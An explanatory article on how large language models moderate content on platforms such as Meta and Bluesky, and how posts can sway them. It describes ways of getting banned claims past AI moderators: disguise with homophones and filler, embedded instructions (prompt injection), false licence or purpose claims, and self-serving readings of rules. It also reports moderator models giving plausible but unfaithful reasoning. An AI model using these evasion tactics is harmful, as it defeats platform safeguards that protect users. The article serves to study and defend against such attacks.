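# Content that argues with AI moderators on online platforms

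## How does a language model moderate content, and what did it replace?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules, and removing, labelling or restricting what breaks them. It covers posts, comments, images, profiles and advertisements, as well as users' appeals against decisions. There is far too much content for people to review alone, so platforms combine human reviewers with software. The usual software has been a *fixed classifier*, which a company trains on labelled examples to score content for each of a set list of categories, such as nudity or hate speech. Platforms are now handing part of the work to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An *LLM moderator* takes in content, usually with a written policy, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Because reasons given in the content can affect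 that verdict, a user can try to influence it by writing a post that justifies itself, claims an exception or proposes a convenient reading of the rules. Whether that works depends on how the moderation system reaches its verdict.

### One post, two pipelines

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a threatening message and posts a screenshot of it, with a caption asking her friends to report the sender. The platform bans threats of violence but lets people show threats they have received.

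In the older pipeline, long before she posts, policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of examples, and engineers train a classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier is never given the policy text, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to learn the rule from what the examples marked unsafe have in common. It gives her post a score, say 0.83 for "threat". Suppose the platform automatically removes anything above 0.95, leaves up anything below 0.60, and sends the rest to a person. A reviewer reads the caption, understands that the woman is the target of the threat, and leaves the post up.

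If the score had been 0.97, the platform would have removed a permitted post, which is a *false positive*. A real threat worded unlike any of the training examples might score 0.30 and stay up, which is a *false negative*. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so people who test these systems report two numbers. *Precision* (P) is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and *recall* (R) is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

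Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured an older kind of moderation pipeline in use at the social network Bluesky. A commercial service called Hive automatically assigns six labels, mostly for sexual and graphic material, and human moderators assign three that depend more on meaning: rude, intolerance and threat. On 1,000 random posts, the pipeline had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that everything it flagged was a violation but it missed about seven in eight violations. Platforms' own error figures can be harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but that content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, most of which were never candidates for removal.

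When an LLM moderator reviews the woman's post, its input contains the platform's rule on threats, including the exception, followed by the text of the screenshot and the caption. The model writes out some reasoning (the image contains a threat, the caption indicates that the poster received it, the rule permits this) and ends with a verdict that the post may stay. Nobody had to collect and label a thousand screenshots of received threats first. The caption, which mattered mainly to the human reviewer in the older pipeline, now determines the model's verdict.

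### Putting the policy in the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave this arrangement its name. The text of the moderation policy goes into the prompt, which is the text a model receives as input, next to the content to be judged. The main advantage is that rules can be changed quickly. In the older pipeline, staff must revise the guidelines and engineers must retrain the classifier, often on old labels that nobody has time to redo. With policy-as-prompt, someone only has to edit the policy text. When OpenAI launches a product, it uses this method to start with strict policies and adjust them as it learns what the risks are in practice. A small site with no labelled data can do the same. In OpenAI's example, a gaming forum could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating.

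The other attraction is that the model gives reasons for its verdict. If it misinterpreted a clause of the policy, those reasons may show the policy team what to correct, which a score of 0.83 cannot do.

Moderation by prompt depends heavily on how the policy is worded. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, argue that a large labelled dataset has a useful redundancy, because many of the errors made by annotators who misread the policy cancel out across thousands of labels. A prompt lacks this redundancy. They tested several rewordings of the same policy with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had nearly equal accuracy, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but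 produced different verdicts on the same items. A platform that tracked only average accuracy would miss that small changes in punctuation or phrasing had moved some users' posts from allowed to forbidden. Stronger models may be more consistent, but this result is a reason to check.

Palla and colleagues added new facts and examples to the policy, rather than more words for the same content. Average accuracy rose, though unevenly across categories, so length itself was not the problem.

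### A documented example: gpt-oss-safeguard

Most platforms publish little about their LLM moderators. The one with the fullest public description is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download and run. The larger has about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the smaller about 20 billion. Each model takes a policy and the content to classify under it, and returns a conclusion along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The models follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

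OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with the general models OpenAI made them from, with Safety Reasoner, and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model from the same year. It uses three tests. The internal one gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy. The other two use public datasets and F1 scores.

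| Model | Right on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look worse than they are. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only about 48% of the time. Comparing the safeguard models with the models they were trained from is more informative, and shows that training on applying policies added 11 to 14 points. On the public sets the differences are a few points at most, and on ToxicChat the big general model still scored slightly higher than both.

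OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it at the classifier's own task, so the older method may remain better for a complex risk that a platform knows well. Reasoning also takes too much time and computing power to run on everything people post. OpenAI therefore keeps fixed classifiers and runs them first. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall flag anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they flag. In some cases it runs in the background, so that the user does not wait and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

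Because of this layering, an argument in a post can affect the decision only if the small classifier in the first layer flags the post and sends it to a model that can evaluate the argument.

### Rules or examples?

Platforms can instruct a general model by putting a policy in the prompt or by showing it past decisions to generalise from. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts, which they labelled themselves. For the first, they supplied Bluesky's policy in growing detail, from bare label definitions to about 3,000 words covering principles, scope and exceptions. Meta's policy, by their count, runs to more than 26,000 words. For the second, they supplied ten past decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts.

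At their best, the two methods performed almost equally well. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples, against 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, scored 0.52 and 0.47. But examples cost 2.7 times as much as policy text with Gemini and 32 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower, because every query had to include dozens of old posts with their images. With only the label definitions, the models flagged far too many posts, and adding the policy's detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate.

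The near-tripling of Bluesky's F1 came entirely from recall, which rose from 0.12 to 0.67, while precision fell from 1.00 to 0.55. Almost half of what Gemini flagged among ordinary posts broke no rules, which amounts to roughly a dozen posts in every thousand. The random sample contained fewer than thirty violations, so the second decimal in these scores means little. The result still supports the narrower point that a general model with a written policy can find many violations that the older pipeline misses.

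A model given a policy may not use it. Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored only 0.24 on the random posts even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, while the general model it derives from scored 0.44. Models that did use the policy used it selectively. When asked for supporting passages, Gemma 4 never cited half of the policy's 177 rules. Where it called a post rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. Both cited real rules, and human judges often disagreed about which model had decided better.

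### How far the change has gone

Most of the public detail about deployment concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025, Meta said that language models were already outperforming people in selected policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps wherever they consistently beat its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The announcement does not call these systems language models, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) does. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which tests to publish and gave no sample sizes, so the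 figures show little more than that the systems can do well on some tasks. People would still make the hardest decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

Meta has moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the company's human review requests. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that they were to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target above 90%. The Decoder dates the first half of the change to 2025, but a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026 and reports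 that the plan covers advertisements as well as posts.

These percentages measure work that people would otherwise have done. In the example of the woman's screenshot, Meta's language model has replaced the reviewer who read her caption, though fixed classifiers may well still screen content first. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes staff complaints about the results, and Meta rejects the criticism. The change extends beyond Meta. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, announces research towards guidance for the whole industry.

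Meta's researchers have also published a method for turning a general model into a moderator. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, start from a shortage: trained expert reviewers produce only a few hundred labels a week. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For each item the model writes a group of answers, each answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, and the update depends on how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

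$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. On three tasks from Meta's production data, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched models trained to imitate tens of thousands. On one task, training on 61 selected examples worked as well as training on the full set of 677. The researchers selected them by asking an untrained model about each example six times and keeping those on which its answers conflicted.

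When the researchers rewarded the model only for the correct final label, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. When they first taught it a proper format by example, the reasoning stayed long and tidy, but it tended to justify the expected label plausibly, with no firmer basis in the policy. Adding rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61, though the error margins overlapped. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought can contain invented policy language. The reasons a model gives for a verdict are useful to a policy team, but they are weaker evidence of what produced the verdict than they appear to be.

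Reasoning also makes score thresholds less useful. A fixed classifier gives doubtful cases scores in the middle of the scale, so they can be sent to a person for review. A reasoning model has usually written out its conclusion before it gives the final label, so the probability of that label is close to 0 or 1 and few cases score in the middle. Liu and colleagues recovered some of these middle scores by averaging over several separate chains of reasoning. On another task, they had the model make a first decision, answer some narrower questions and then decide again. At a fixed precision of 90%, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

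### One stream of text

The same paper writes down what the model receives:

$$q = \operatorname{concat}(\text{Instruction};\ \text{Policy};\ \text{Content})$$

"Concat" is short for concatenate, which means to join end to end. The platform's rules and the user's post become a single sequence, and the headings that separate them are just more text in it. The paper's sample prompt goes beyond the formula. It starts with a line of instruction, followed by the post and the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, nearly all of it written by the user. The policy comes last, set out step by step.

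Security researchers call the crudest abuse of this arrangement *prompt injection*, in which someone with no authority over the model places text in its input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Developers try to prevent this by marking each part of the input with a role and training the model to rank the roles, so that the operator's messages outrank the user's. The model can still fail to follow the ranking. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model produce a phrase that the operator has forbidden unless a secret condition holds. The larger safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time and the smaller 51.2%, each below the general model it came from (78.0% and 63.9%). OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which it did not design these models for, so the figures do not estimate how often a post could hijack a moderator. They do show that training the models to apply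 policies did not make them better at telling whose instructions to follow.

A post can also sway the model without giving it orders, as the woman's caption did. Her caption made a claim that was decisive under the policy, and the model had only her word for it. Unless a platform takes the rules out of the prompt and has ordinary code apply them, an LLM moderator bases its verdict on a single text that contains both the rules and the post, so the person with the most to gain from the verdict has written part of that text.

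## What can a post say to a language model that it could not say to a classifier?

Suppose a company advertises plant-extract capsules as a cure for diabetes. The platform bans ads that claim a product cures a disease, except for licensed medicines. The capsules are an unlicensed food supplement, so the ad breaks the rule, and either kind of moderator should catch it in its plain form. A fixed classifier gives it a high score because it resembles ads that annotators marked as violations. An LLM moderator identifies the cure claim, finds no licence and rejects the ad.

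The advertiser can use *disguise*, making the claim hard to detect. It can use an *embedded instruction*, which is text that orders the moderator to approve the ad. Or it can use an *embedded argument*, leaving the claim in plain view and adding a reason to allow it. Disguise can work on any detector. A fixed classifier cannot follow an order or weigh a reason, although the words in either may still shift its score a little.

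### Disguise

In the disguised ad, the advertiser misspells the name of the disease, uses a slang term customers will recognise, prints the claim in tiny letters on a photo of the bottle, or hides it in harmless text. Each trick relies on customers understanding something that the software misses. If the moderator recovers the claim, the disguise fails, because the rule still bans the claim.

Harmless filler can mislead a fixed classifier. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) describes an attack on hate-speech classifiers that removed the spaces from hateful messages and added the word "love". One classifier's F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.52. The researchers chose "love" because they expected it to be rare in hate speech and therefore to lower a message's hate-speech score, though it gave no reason to allow the message.

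The most useful evidence on disguise in real advertising comes from Chinese online shops. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from product listings in six categories, the largest of which is health supplements. Sellers had used homophones, emojis, euphemisms, and cropped or blurred pictures to get prohibited claims past review. A model receives rules based on Chinese advertising law and must identify which of them, if any, a listing breaks. An answer counts towards *full accuracy* only if it names exactly the right violations.

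When the researchers gave models the rules for one product category at a time, the best full accuracy was 31.6% on text (GPT-4.1) and 27.0% on images (GPT-4o). Human experts scored 57.0% and 51.4%. The models' scores are low partly because the researchers discarded every listing on which all their screening models agreed, which removed the easy ones, and because many of the violation types overlapped. After the researchers merged the overlapping types into one list of 26, GPT-4o's full accuracy on images rose to almost 60%, even though the instructions were about six times longer.

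Newer general models do not seem much better at this. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports full accuracy on the images, averaged over three versions of the instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 46.9% and Kimi K2.5 53.4%. Alibaba's own safety model, which was trained on part of the benchmark, scored 58.9%. The original figures for GPT-4o, averaged the same way, give 48.2%. The comparison is rough because the newer figures cover only the benchmark's test images.

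Xu and colleagues also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's errors by cause. In 79 of them, the model had correctly spotted the suspicious content but then either failed to find the rule that applied (46) or misunderstood it (33). Missing, distorted or overlooked information explained nearly all the rest. So many of the errors that look like failures to see through disguise come from difficulty applying complicated rules to claims the model has already understood, and an advertiser can exploit that difficulty without hiding anything.

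Disguise still works against language models. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,002 Chinese posts that moderation had missed until users reported them, and had a model rewrite them repeatedly. After twelve rounds, on average 80.3% of the rewrites got past seven leading LLMs with their harmful meaning still recognisable.

### Orders and reasons

Now the advertiser states the cure claim openly and adds a line ordering the moderating system to approve the post. This is prompt injection, and an LLM moderator might follow the order. A fixed classifier would only score the line as more text.

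In principle, a moderator can deal with embedded instructions by ignoring them all. Nothing in an ad should count as an order to the moderator, so it would lose nothing it needs to judge the ad. Arguments are harder to deal with because they can include facts the moderator needs. The cure rule depends on whether the product is a licensed medicine, and the ad is an obvious place to find out. A moderator that ignored everything in an ad bearing on the rule would reject ads for licensed medicines too.

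*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) is named for an attack that changes a model's verdict without changing its task or commanding a particular label. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, judged whether comments were toxic. The researchers added either text meant to override the task or false criteria for toxicity, and measured the *flip rate*, the share of initially correct verdicts that the added text reversed.

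| Added text | Flip rate, no defence | Flip rate, defensive instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Several override techniques combined | 55.2% | 7.5% |
| False criteria, with reasoning that applies them | 89.9% | 85.4% |

The defence stopped most of the overrides but hardly affected the false criteria. One override technique, which changes the subject gradually, still succeeded every time, so overrides are not always easier to block than false criteria. A model this small may also be easier to mislead than the ones large platforms use. But the gap between the two rows is what one would expect if the defence trains a model to refuse orders without making it less likely to accept reasons.

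### Four kinds of argument

The simplest argument is a false claim about the item. Suppose the advertiser writes that the capsules have a medicine licence. A fixed classifier might lower the ad's score, but only because the ad now looks more like permitted ads, many of which mention licences. An LLM moderator can reason that the rule allows cure claims for licensed medicines, that the capsules are a licensed medicine, and that the ad may therefore run. This reasoning is valid, but the premise that the capsules are licensed is false. Detecting that requires checking the public register of medicines, because a closer reading of the ad would not reveal it.

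The advertiser could instead write that the platform's staff have already approved the ad. The cure rule does not mention prior approval, so a model that applies the rule strictly should ignore this claim. The claim may still work by suggesting that someone with more authority has decided. The platform can check it against its own records.

The second kind is **a claimed purpose**. Many policies contain a *purpose exception*, a clause that allows otherwise banned content when it serves an end such as news, education or condemnation. The cure rule has no such exception. If the platform also let people reproduce false health claims to warn others about them, the advertiser could add a caption presenting the ad as an example of misleading marketing and keep the link to buy the capsules.

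A fixed classifier is likely to miss the caption's point, whether the caption is honest or not. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech, in which people answer hatred, and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. An LLM moderator can do better because it can take a post's purpose into account, but this also means that a false purpose can mislead it. *Yuvion VL* lists educational, news and artistic framing among the evasion tactics found in production systems.

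A post that claims a purpose also gives the moderator a justification for allowing it, which the moderator may have to provide. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their verdicts on Bluesky posts, they required exact quotations from the policy even for posts the models had allowed, to explain why those posts were acceptable. The request came after the verdicts, so it could not have influenced them. But if a platform requires such a justification for every approval, a model will find one more easily for an ad whose caption points to an exception in the policy.

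A purpose is harder to check than a licence, because no register records what people intend. The platform has to infer it from other evidence, such as whether the account sells the capsules.

With **a proposed reading of the rule**, the advertiser admits that the capsules are an unlicensed supplement but disputes what the rule means. The ad might include a note claiming that the ban covers only promises of permanent recovery, and that this ad promises less. A fixed classifier has no rule to reinterpret because training has already set its boundary, whereas an LLM moderator interprets the rule afresh for each item, with the advertiser's interpretation in the same input. Palla and colleagues found that small changes in a policy's wording can alter verdicts, and a proposed reading lets the advertiser add its own wording. The false criteria in the toxic-comment experiment were an argument of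 this kind.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*. They gave models false feedback from a supposed human reviewer. Some of it changed what counts as hateful, and some gave a reason to classify a particular post differently, for instance as humour or in-group language. Gemini 2.5 lost more accuracy when the feedback changed the definition, and Gemma 4 lost more when it reinterpreted the post. A platform that tested only one kind of argument could therefore badly misjudge how robust its moderator is.

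The last kind of argument is **pure rhetoric**, which has no bearing on the rule. The advertiser praises the moderator's fairness, appeals to its consistency by mentioning similar ads it has approved, or pleads that a rejection would ruin a family business. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes seven techniques of this sort. A fixed classifier would react to these words much as it reacts to "love", based on the kind of content they usually appear in. An LLM has learned from many human conversations, where flattery and pity affect people's decisions, so it could plausibly have learned some of the same responses.

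Some evidence suggests that rhetoric adds little to a plausible explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain explanation supporting the wrong answer lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5. How rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked. Empty explanations, which had the form of a reason but contained no information about the image, made the models slightly stricter.

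Judging pictures is a different task from moderating ads. Every persuasive explanation in the experiment also gave reasons specific to the image, so the result does not show the effect of flattery alone. Still, a plausible note would probably serve an advertiser better than an eloquent one.

### Hard cases

**A post can include a true statement of its purpose.** Suppose a diabetes charity posts the supplement ad with a caption warning people not to believe it. The caption is true, but it is still an embedded argument because it gives the moderator a reason to allow a banned claim. The dishonest advertiser could use the same caption word for word. If the moderator sees only the post, this is an *underdetermined case*, because the verdict depends on who is posting and whether they sell the capsules, and reading the post more skillfully would not reveal either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines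 a related problem with reclaimed slurs, and treats as an open question whether models apply even their own stated policies to them.

A comedian posts a mock ad for a capsule that cures diabetes, baldness and bad luck, and labels it satire. A visible label can help make the post satire because it changes how people read it, whereas claiming that a product is licensed does not make it licensed. The satire label is therefore both an argument to the moderator and part of the content being moderated. It deserves much less weight in a text field that only software reads, because it cannot change how people read the post. If the post takes real orders for the capsules, the label is false, however prominent it is.

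**A quotation of the rules.** A user whose ad was rejected copies out the cure rule, quotes the ad, and argues that the platform should let sellers describe traditional remedies. Like the advertiser's note, the post contains a banned claim and a proposed reading of the rule, but the user is trying to persuade other people to change the rule and is not asking for a verdict on this post. An LLM moderator may miss the difference and apply the proposed reading. Or it may remove the post because of the quoted claim, a mistake that fixed classifiers also make. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) cites earlier work in which detectors flagged people for quoting slurs they were objecting to. In its own data, counter-speech still scored as highly toxic after the researchers removed the quotations and replaced the slurs, so quotation cannot have been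 the main reason for the high scores.

An advertiser who surrounds the cure claim with recipes and weather reports is disguising it, because the added text neither addresses the moderator nor gives a reason to allow the claim. The disguise can still work. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, in which similar texts lie close together. Toxic messages with little harmless text around them lay close to other toxic messages, but those with a lot lay close to harmless ones.

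Filler can mention a machine and still serve only to disguise a post. *No offence, Bert -- I insult only humans!* (2023) added strings of positive words to insults and, in some trials, put a label before those words saying they were meant for a bot. The label shows human readers which words to skip, but it gives the classifier no reason to allow the insult.

Relevant filler is harder to categorize because it can be a disguise to a classifier and an argument to an LLM. Suppose the advertiser surrounds the cure claim with accurate paragraphs about diet, blood sugar and when to see a doctor. These may lower a fixed classifier's score by diluting the claim, whereas an LLM moderator may infer from them that the ad is health education and apply an exception that the advertiser never mentioned.

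## Why do the policy's own exceptions help the adversary?

Many embedded arguments would fail if a platform's moderator ignored whatever users claim about their purpose, but the platform's own policy usually makes that impossible. Under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules, people may repeat a slur to condemn it, report on it or describe themselves, as long as their intention is clear. Under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* rules, people may report on, neutrally discuss or condemn a terrorist group, but they must make their intent clear, and Meta removes ambiguous posts by default. Someone who quotes the group directly, without a caption that does one of those three things, breaks the ban on supporting it.

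YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that YouTube spelled out its exceptions in at least six policies in December 2025. YouTube says reviewers first check whether a video breaks a rule, then look at what context the uploader has added and where. Footage of open wounds in surgery is more likely to stay up if the video explains the operation, and less likely if the title promises to gross viewers out. YouTube publishes these examples as advice to uploaders. Honest users need the advice, but dishonest users can also learn from it what to write.

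Platforms have good reason to allow exceptions. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four posts that Meta removed and later restored after deciding the removals were mistakes, including one about infection risks after skin loss.

### Drawing a clause as a set of rules

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. It breaks public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into *atomic rules*, the smallest conditions that a moderator can check separately. A *content rule* concerns what the image or text shows. A *context rule* concerns the setting, such as whether the audience is children. Claims about purpose enter a policy through *justification rules*, which concern why someone posted the content.

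These rules relate to each other in four ways. A *gating* rule must hold before another applies. A *threshold* rule makes another stricter or more lenient without reversing it. An *override* cancels or replaces another rule's effect. *Independent* rules apply side by side.

YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* include a clause on road accidents, which fits the scheme like this:

1. The starting point is a content rule: the footage shows people injured in a road accident.
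2. YouTube bans such footage when the uploader intends to shock or disgust viewers. That intent is a justification rule, and it gates the ban.
3. An educational or documentary purpose is another justification rule. It can override the ban.
4. The override has a gate of its own. The explanation must be in the video's images or audio, and putting it only in the title or description is not enough.
5. YouTube may restrict the video to signed-in adults instead of removing it. The adult audience is a context rule, which shifts the threshold for how graphic the footage may be.
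6. The ban on encouraging violence is independent. A video that explains the accident and also urges people to cause another one still breaks it.

A dashcam clip of a crash titled "Crazy accident" matches one of YouTube's own examples of banned content. YouTube may keep the same footage up for adults if it comes with news coverage that explains what happened. The footage itself does not show why the uploader posted it.

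In 30 of the 31 overrides in RuleSafe-VL, a justification rule overrides a content rule. Claiming a purpose is therefore usually the best way to reverse a verdict against a post that contains banned content. The proportion may be lower in other policy areas, because the researchers chose these three (nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury) partly for their many exceptions. The ban on cure claims for unlicensed supplements, for example, depends on whether the product has a licence rather than on the poster's purpose.

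### Cases that reading cannot decide

A case is *decidable* if the correct verdict under the policy is the same for every possibility the evidence leaves open. It is *underdetermined* if a missing fact could change the verdict, as with the diabetes charity's post.

If the dashcam clip has no sound or title, a moderator can't tell whether the policy allows it. The clip may stay if the uploader is reporting news and adds an explanation, but it must be removed if the uploader wants to shock people. If the uploader urges viewers to drive into crowds, the moderator can decide to remove it, because no educational purpose would justify keeping it.

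A platform can settle unclear cases by adopting a default. Meta, for example, removes posts about terrorist groups when the poster's intent is unclear. The default lets the moderator decide every post that doesn't state its purpose. But it also lets an author turn a removal into an approval by adding a single sentence about purpose, which a dishonest author can write as easily as an honest one.

Suppose the clip now has a calm, factual narration presenting it as local news. The moderator has learned what the uploader claims, but not whether the claim is true. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much the claim is worth. Let $H$ stand for an honest purpose, $D$ for a dishonest one and $t$ for the text:

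$$\frac{P(H\mid t)}{P(D\mid t)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(t\mid H)}{P(t\mid D)}$$

The last fraction compares how often honest and dishonest uploaders write such a text. If they write it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the text changes nothing. In that case, if one in five people who post such clips wanted to shock viewers, so did one in five of those who added a perfect narration. A better model can estimate these numbers more accurately, but it cannot separate honest claims from false ones when the only evidence for an exception is the author's word and liars can use the same words.

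Many liars are careless. Someone who posts robbery footage for laughs may put a laughing emoji on it, which is one of YouTube's examples of content less likely to get an exception. Close reading catches such people, but it is least useful against uploaders who have studied the exceptions. An experiment that uses only clumsy false claims would therefore overstate how well a moderator can detect lies.

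A better objection is that some exceptions depend on how the author presents the content, regardless of the author's intent. YouTube requires the explanation of a crash to be in the images or audio because viewers are most likely to notice it there. A moderator can check this by watching the video. Even a dishonest uploader who explains the crash gives viewers some of the context the exception is meant to provide. The uploader may still invent the facts, though, and YouTube says that educational framing does not excuse content meant to shock.

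Other exceptions depend on facts that the way a post is presented cannot establish. The Oversight Board's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts, one from France and one from India. Both came from pages that share news and showed a teacher hitting a child. Meta's policy banned such videos "regardless of sharing intent", so claiming a good purpose could not make a post comply. Only specialist staff could make an exception, through a *newsworthiness allowance*, which Meta used just 32 times between June 2023 and June 2024.

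Meta removed the French video without human review and upheld the removal on appeal. It reversed its decision while preparing its submission to the Board, because the child's face was blurred and a lawyer for the child's parents had shared the video with local media, which Meta took as a sign of the parents' consent. Meta said that the outcome might have changed if either fact had been different. Anyone could see the blurring, but no one could have learned of the lawyer's action from the post, even by reading the caption more carefully.

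Meta had no such evidence of consent for the Indian video and kept it down. A majority of the Board ordered Meta to restore it, finding that the child was hard to identify and the public interest high. A minority would have removed both. The Board also recommended a written exception for videos shared to condemn or report abuse, limited to those in which viewers cannot identify the child. It wanted only specialist teams to apply the exception, and only to cases escalated to them. Meta could then consider a post's purpose without every caption automatically triggering an exception.

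When a claim matters and the post cannot prove it, the moderator should look for other evidence or defer. In another case, Facebook removed a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels because the user had not stated a purpose, but the Oversight Board found support for the user's explanation in comments from friends. A platform may also be able to check a claim against outside records. If the moderator defers, the platform must still decide whether to leave the post up while someone investigates, but the moderator avoids treating an unsupported claim as proven.

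### Do models recognise these cases?

RuleSafe-VL tests this with 93 atomic rules, 92 relations and 2,166 image-text pairs. Experts classed 1,248 of the pairs as underdetermined, but that share reflects the benchmark's design and is little evidence of how common such posts are. To label the pairs, the researchers queried two commercial models twice each, sent every disagreement to experts, and had a sample of 300 unanimous cases audited.

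They then ran ten models through four tasks. The main measure is Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The human scores are averages for two trained experts on a sample of 450 cases.

| Task | Best model | Best score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which atomic rules does the post satisfy? | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
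| How do the rules relate to each other? | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Is there enough evidence to decide? | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| What is the verdict once the audience and purpose are known? | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Share of posts with the right verdict in every context supplied | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

On the first task, models were better at identifying what a post contained than why someone had posted it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on content rules and 67.4 on justification rules. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety work, scored highest on content rules at 83.7 but only 35.9 on justification rules. It also scored zero on overrides when it had to work out how rules relate, so it can detect banned material but can't reliably identify what would make that material permissible.

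The third task bears most directly on unverifiable claims, and the large commercial models did badly at it. They tended to treat underdetermined cases as decidable. Gemini 3.1 recognised between 4% and 13% of underdetermined cases, depending on the policy family, GPT-5.4 between 14% and 34%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 33% and 54%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B recognised between 72% and 82%, but it also called many decidable cases underdetermined. A model that labelled almost everything decidable still scored 34.6, so the best score of 64.5 is about halfway between that and the human experts' score.

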